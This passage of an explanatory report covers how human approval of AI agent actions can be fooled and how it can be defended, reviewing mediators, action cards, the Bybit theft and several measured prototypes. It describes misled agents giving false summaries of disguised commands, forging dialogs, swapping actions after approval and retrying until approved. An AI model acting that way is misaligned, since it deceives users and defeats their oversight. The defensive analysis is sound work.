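| A link hides the file's location | Needs the dialog to show the target | Needs the harness to supply the target | Acts on the real location |
| A false reason makes the command seem safe | May believe it | May believe it | Ignores it |
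| The command damages files in the project | Can refuse | Can block it | Normally permits it |

The last row shows the sandbox's main weakness. Because the agent has to edit the project, a sandbox will usually let it delete Ana's work or insert a harmful line into her code.

Products can combine the methods. Magentic-UI runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and also asks the user before it takes a step that can't be undone. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a defence called CAPER, which first runs each of a coding agent's commands in a container with no network access. CAPER can then consider what the command did when deciding whether to block it, so a misleading name or summary matters less. If it blocks the command, it restores the container to its earlier state. A harmful program might still do nothing harmful in the trial and cause damage later, and commands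 that need the network can't be tested properly.

A sandbox on Ana's computer also can't stop an agent from misusing an online account that it is allowed to reach. The sandbox can't distinguish an email to the wrong person from any other connection to her mail provider. The provider has to enforce the limit, as with the read-only mailbox access that OWASP suggests.

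## Showing the real action instead of the agent's description

A sandbox or a mail provider can limit what an approved action does, but many harmful actions fall within those limits. A person has to judge these actions from the dialog, so the dialog has to describe them truthfully. Weng proposes that a separate program examine each action and write the description instead of the agent. The idea comes from digital signatures and payments, where engineers dealt with false displays long before AI agents existed.

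### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is a value calculated from a file's data and a secret key. Other people can use the signature to check that the key's holder signed exactly that data. But the signer reads only what a program displays. If the program displays a contract for $100 and passes a contract for $10,000 to the signing software, the signature will be valid for a contract the signer never saw. Engineers call the requirement that the displayed content match the signed data "what you see is what you sign".

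A hardware wallet, a small device that holds the secret keys to a person's cryptocurrency, usually has its own screen so that the user can see the actual transaction before approving it. The user's computer prepares the transaction, and the device displays the details and signs once the user confirms. As Weng explains, the details go from a protected chip straight to the screen, bypassing software that an attacker could alter. Malicious software on the computer can still send the device a different transaction, but the screen will show that transaction instead of the one the user intended.

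European payment rules tie an approval to what the payer saw. Gervais explains in *What proof of human presence must mean* that for remote electronic payments covered by the rules, the payer must be able to see the amount and recipient. The approval code must be specific to both, and a change to either must invalidate it.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves emptied a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit, taking about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, although at least three people had to sign each transaction from the wallet. Bybit collected the signatures through a web application called Safe{Wallet}. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), an interim investigation by the security company Sygnia found that the attackers had apparently compromised a Safe developer's machine and added a script aimed at Bybit. DL News reports that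 a second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusions. Bybit says that neither firm found that Bybit's own systems had been compromised, and that Safe confirmed that Safe's environment had been.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the deception from the altered script. A signer saw a routine transfer on the web page. When the signer approved it, the script replaced the transaction with one that would give the attackers control of the wallet, and sent the replacement to the signer's device. After the device had signed, the script put the original details back. Rivas and colleagues infer that the other signers therefore saw the routine transfer on the page too.

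Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he described the signing in a livestream two hours after the theft. He said the page had displayed the correct address and that he hadn't checked the transaction on his Ledger, a hardware wallet, before signing.

Checking might not have helped him much. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and substituted transactions would look in a wallet and found small differences in data that people can't read. The most important difference was a single number, which let outside code change the wallet itself. Even that wasn't a clear warning, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with the same number in January. Some hardware wallets can show a transaction as labelled fields, but one field here contained a further encoded instruction that the device couldn't decode. Approving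 data that the device can't display readably is called blind signing.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers use a separate, secure computer to calculate the transaction's hash and compare it with the hash on the hardware wallet. This could reveal a substituted transaction without anyone needing to understand the coded instruction. But the signers need to give the second computer the transaction they intended. If they copy the details from a compromised source, the hashes may match even when the transaction is wrong.

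Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that made only the few kinds of transfer it needed, so that the device could describe each one in readable terms. This is harder for an agent that can run any shell command. If Ana's harness sent its approval dialogs to her phone, an attacker who controlled her computer screen couldn't change them, but she still might not know what the command she was approving would do.

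### Four conditions for an honest approval

Weng defines Consent Integrity by four conditions and has built a prototype that covers some of them. A program called the mediator stands between the agent and the machine.

| Condition | What it requires | Status in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | The mediator writes the dialog from the action itself, not from the agent's description | Built, but relies on interception that Weng assumes |
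| Faithfulness | The dialog includes every fact that matters for security, even if the command disguises it | Built, but incomplete |
| Trusted path | The agent can't draw on the dialog, cover it or answer it | Assumed |
| Binding | No other action can run under the approval | Built, but relies on the same interception |

The facts that matter under the faithfulness condition are whether an action runs downloaded code, reads passwords or keys, deletes anything irreversibly, gains higher privileges, writes outside the project, or connects to the network, and where any such connections lead.

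A trusted path is hard to provide in a terminal. The agent's output and the approval dialog usually share one window, so a misled agent could print a convincing imitation of the dialog. Weng considers the path weakest in a terminal on a shared machine and strongest on a separate channel, such as another device.

No program can meet the faithfulness condition for every action. A compiled program, for example, may be impossible to analyse fully before it runs. Weng therefore offers a weaker, "analyser-relative" condition. The mediator has to report every relevant fact that its analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser can't classify an action, the mediator marks it as uninspectable or high-risk. The aim is to prevent silent approval bypasses, in which a dangerous action runs without a statement of the danger or a warning that the mediator couldn't inspect the action.

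This changes what a person can conclude from a dialog. Under the weaker version, a clean description should mean that the mediator was able to inspect the command and found none of the listed dangers. If the mediator can't inspect a command, it could do anything, and Ana has to refuse it, investigate it herself or take a chance.

### One command from interception to execution

Suppose an attacker has misled Ana's agent into running a disguised command that downloads a program and starts it. The agent describes the command as "Apply the recommended editor settings", a false description that Weng uses as an example. With a complete mediator, the following would happen:

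1. **Interception.** The agent submits the command, and the mediator holds it before anything runs. The operating system must block every other route by which the agent could run commands, change files or use the network.
2. **Decoding.** The mediator removes padding and undoes the disguise, one layer at a time. It finds that the command would run code from the internet.
3. **Display.** The dialog states this danger, gives the address the code comes from and shows the actual command. If it includes the agent's sentence about editor settings, it labels the sentence as untrusted.
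4. **Approval.** Ana answers through a channel that the agent can't reach. The mediator stores her answer with a hash of the exact action.
5. **Comparison.** Just before execution, the mediator computes the hash of the action it is about to run. If the two hashes differ, it refuses.
6. **Execution.** If they match, the action runs.

In this example, Ana would presumably refuse at the fourth step. The hash comparison protects her when she approves a harmless command and the agent then tries to substitute another.

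Some commands only name a script, so even decoding them reveals little. The prototype reads the script and analyses its contents in the same way. It also tracks where files came from during a session. If the agent downloads a file and runs it ten steps later, the mediator treats this as running code from the network. If the agent wrote the file itself and the analyser found nothing wrong, the mediator doesn't need to request approval again. Hossain and colleagues' Cumulative Consent Ledger uses similar tracking to supply the earlier steps that make an apparently ordinary action harmful.

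This history isn't fully reliable. When a build tool turns source code into a program, the prototype treats the program as trusted because the tool is trusted, but the tool may have included code from strangers.

### What the prototype caught and missed

Weng's main safety test used GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The catalogue yielded 1,330 commands that misused 478 programs.

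| Result | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a stated danger | 405 | 30.5% |
| Flagged as uninspectable | 792 | 59.5% |
| Passed silently | 133 | 10.0% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the abuses, but in two thirds of those cases it warned only that it couldn't interpret the command.

The silent passes varied in seriousness. In 85 cases, the command wrote to a temporary folder, which the prototype treated as acceptable. Another 19 commands wrote files inside the project that would become dangerous only if something used them later, and 8 did basic things such as creating a folder. The remaining 21 were failures of analysis, including commands that used a text editor or file viewer in ways the analyser didn't account for.

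To estimate how often the mediator would interrupt normal work, Weng ran it on 28,798 example commands from tldr-pages, a collection of short guides to command-line tools. The mediator asked for approval of 95.9% of them, including the 87.0% of all commands that it marked uninspectable because it couldn't classify them.

Ana might not see that many prompts. The collection covers 6,503 tools and counts each example once, however rarely anybody uses it, whereas an agent probably uses a small set of tools over and over. Some prompts would also be justified, since the examples include commands that delete files. But after answering 50 dialogs, Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command only about 5% of the time, so even a much lower rate of prompting could make people careless.

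Together, the two tests suggest that Ana would learn very little from the uninspectable label. It appeared on 59.5% of the abuses and 87.0% of the ordinary examples, so seeing it would give her no reason to think a command was an attack. A stated danger is more informative, because it appeared on 30.5% of the abuses and about 9% of the ordinary examples. The comparisons are rough because the two collections contain different tools.

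The prototype did much better on attacks that Weng wrote. It explained or flagged all 22 malicious commands, raised no false alarms on 10 harmless ones and blocked all three attempts to substitute an action after approval. This is weak evidence because Weng wrote both the tests and the analyser. An earlier version also let no attacks through in Weng's tests, but it allowed common abuses of trusted tools.

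The GTFOBins result may also slightly overstate how well the prototype works. It at first let through 15.0% of those abuses, and Weng reduced this to 10.0% by improving the detection of certain writes and of access to passwords and keys. An analyser improved in response to one collection may do less well on another.

Weng's paper, dated 1 June 2026, is a single-author preprint that presents the system as a proof of concept. The tests used a program that gave a harmless description while attempting something else, rather than a live commercial agent. No people took part, so the results show what the mediator would flag but don't measure what anyone would refuse. The later papers discussed below test related designs, but none repeats these measurements.

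### The list of trusted tools

Both the silent passes and most of the prompts come from the prototype's list of tools to let through when the analyser finds no danger. Every abuse that passed silently used a tool on this list. Among the ordinary examples, 83.4% were uninspectable simply because their tool wasn't on it.

An agent might use a text file viewer dozens of times a day, so approving each use in a dialog would be tedious for Ana. Putting the viewer on the list avoids those dialogs, but some viewers can also start other programs, and an attacker can exploit any such feature that the analyser doesn't recognise.

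A shorter list reduces silent passes but causes more prompts, and a longer one does the reverse. Weng argues that a mediator that only examines commands before they run can't avoid this trade-off. Better detection can make the trade-off less severe, as it did when silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. To go further, Weng suggests observing what programs do at a lower level, such as their requests to the operating system.

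An employer could also build the list from the tools its developers use. This would probably remove many prompts, but the list would likely include interpreters such as Python. The prototype handles some of these cases by reading the script the interpreter is about to run.

A sandbox would make a longer list less dangerous, because it could still block some of the harm that the mediator missed.

### The same command with a different effect

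The hash comparison only guarantees that the command is the one Ana approved. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested what else could change, using Claude Code and no attacker. In one scenario, the user has approved an exact command that saves selected changes to the project's history. The project contains a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each save, and this hook adds every changed file. The command can therefore also save an edit the user hadn't selected, as it did in 9 of 20 runs.

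A hash of the command would match in all these runs. Weng's mediator reads scripts that a command names, but this command doesn't name the hook, so the mediator would presumably miss it too.

Wang built a stricter form of binding, a token that ties an approval to one person, agent, session, tool, set of arguments, scope and expiry time. When Wang replayed 118 recorded runs against it, the token blocked every attempt by a different agent or session to use the approval. It stopped almost none of the approved commands that had an additional effect, because every recorded detail was correct. Wang's paper is a working draft about one product, and Wang built the projects to contain these traps, so the 45% doesn't indicate how often this happens to real users.

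Many tools for building agents lack even the simpler form of binding. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten of these tools and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed partly, and four let something change the action after approval. In LangGraph and Agno, for example, whoever resumes a paused agent can replace the approved arguments. The study didn't cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

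Binding also can't help if two different actions look the same. Kodathala and colleagues tested the forms an MCP server can use to ask a user a question. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through when the user accepted. The protocol's specification already directs sensitive requests to another method, so this is mainly a warning to developers who use the forms for payments.

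### Measuring the display and the second device

Kodathala and colleagues also built their own gateway and measured how much each part contributed. When an agent sends a tool call, the gateway creates an approval card from the call's arguments. The user approves on a phone with a passkey (a secret key kept on the device), and the gateway then runs the call it stored. If the agent sends back different arguments after the approval, the gateway refuses the request and runs nothing.

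In the main comparison, a misled agent described one action and requested another. The researchers used simulated approvers or language models instead of people.

| Test | Agent's description | Card drawn from the action |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated approver who compares the display with the task | 54% of attacks succeeded | 3% succeeded |
| Simulated approver who believes any text from the agent | 54% succeeded | 54% succeeded, or 5% without the agent's text |
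| 15 language models judging attacks | Refused 30% | Refused 98% |
| The same models judging harmless requests | Refused none | Refused 16% |

One of the attacks was an email with a hidden extra recipient. All 15 models approved it when shown the agent's description, which mentioned only the user's boss, but all 15 refused when shown a card that listed both recipients.

The first simulated approver is better than any real person because it compares every detail with the correct action. The second was given the correct facts on the card but could still believe the false description, which the card also showed, so labelling the agent's text as untrusted may not be enough. The language models weren't misled in this way. For people, leaving the description out of the first view seems sensible, at least for serious actions.

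The true rate of wrongly refused requests was probably lower than 16%, because most of the refusals concerned placeholder text that the researchers had put in messages and files. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

In normal test tasks, the gateway requested approval less than once per task on average, far less often than one would expect from Weng's prototype. This is presumably mainly because the tasks used tools such as "send email", whose arguments have declared meanings. A gateway can copy a recipient from a labelled field without interpreting an arbitrary command. The tested gateway requests approval for any tool without such a declaration and adds a warning to shell commands that contain code for an interpreter. Developers who want accurate approval dialogs could therefore give agents more tools with declared arguments and let them use the shell less.

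The phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted dialog on the agent's own computer. But the phone would matter when the computer's display has been tampered with, and none of the experiments tested that. In the Bybit theft, the web page was false, and only the signer's device showed the substituted transaction.

Unlike a hardware wallet, a passkey signs data without displaying it. The phone shows a web page from the gateway, and an attacker who controlled that page could show the user one action and obtain a signature for another. Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that the gateway runs only what the user approved. The proof assumes that the page accurately shows the action being signed, that the user relies on the card's facts and that nobody else can register a passkey in the user's name. When they removed any of these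 assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

The gateway also did little to stop an agent from sending requests until one was approved. Even with limits on the number of requests, this worked in 45% to 60% of trials, although the result depends on how careless the researchers assumed the approver to be.

For browser agents, *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a similar design. The browser works out the real action, shows it on a card outside the web page and refuses by default. Before acting, it checks that the action still matches the card, in case the page changed between Ana's answer and the agent's click. The design was tested in 24 scenarios with a simulated person answering.

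### Proof that a person approved

In September 2026, iProov, which sells biometric identity checks, published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS). It sets rules for verifying that a person approved a particular action before an agent carries it out. iProov calls the specification experimental, and its example software covers only part of it. *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, a November article by Tsipursky, still describes HAPS as "emerging".

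iProov launched the first service based on it in October. When a company's policy requires human approval, the service holds the action and shows a named person its exact details. If the person agrees, they complete a face check, and the service issues a signed credential that works once and only for that action. If the agent then changes the amount or destination of a payment, the credential no longer matches and the action can't proceed.

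This covers binding, and the face check makes it harder for an agent to approve its own request. HAPS also requires the display to show the exact action the agent is requesting, which is much easier for a payment than for a shell command. iProov's announcement doesn't explain how the service would translate a command into something a manager could judge, and it reports no tests against forged dialogs.

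A successful face check could give a false sense of security. Gervais points out that recognising a person, showing that they are present and confirming that they agreed to a specific action each need separate evidence. Bybit's signers were real, authorised people, and a face check wouldn't have made their transaction easier to read.

HAPS is one company's proposal, and other groups are working on related standards. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes plans for phishing-resistant ways to authorise agents. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, proposes a receipt that links a person's approval to one exact action. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit, so its publication doesn't mean a standards body has endorsed it.

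Tsipursky recommends that such records also include the version of the action the person saw. If a dialog was forged, an investigator could then see that the text on Ana's screen didn't match the action that ran.
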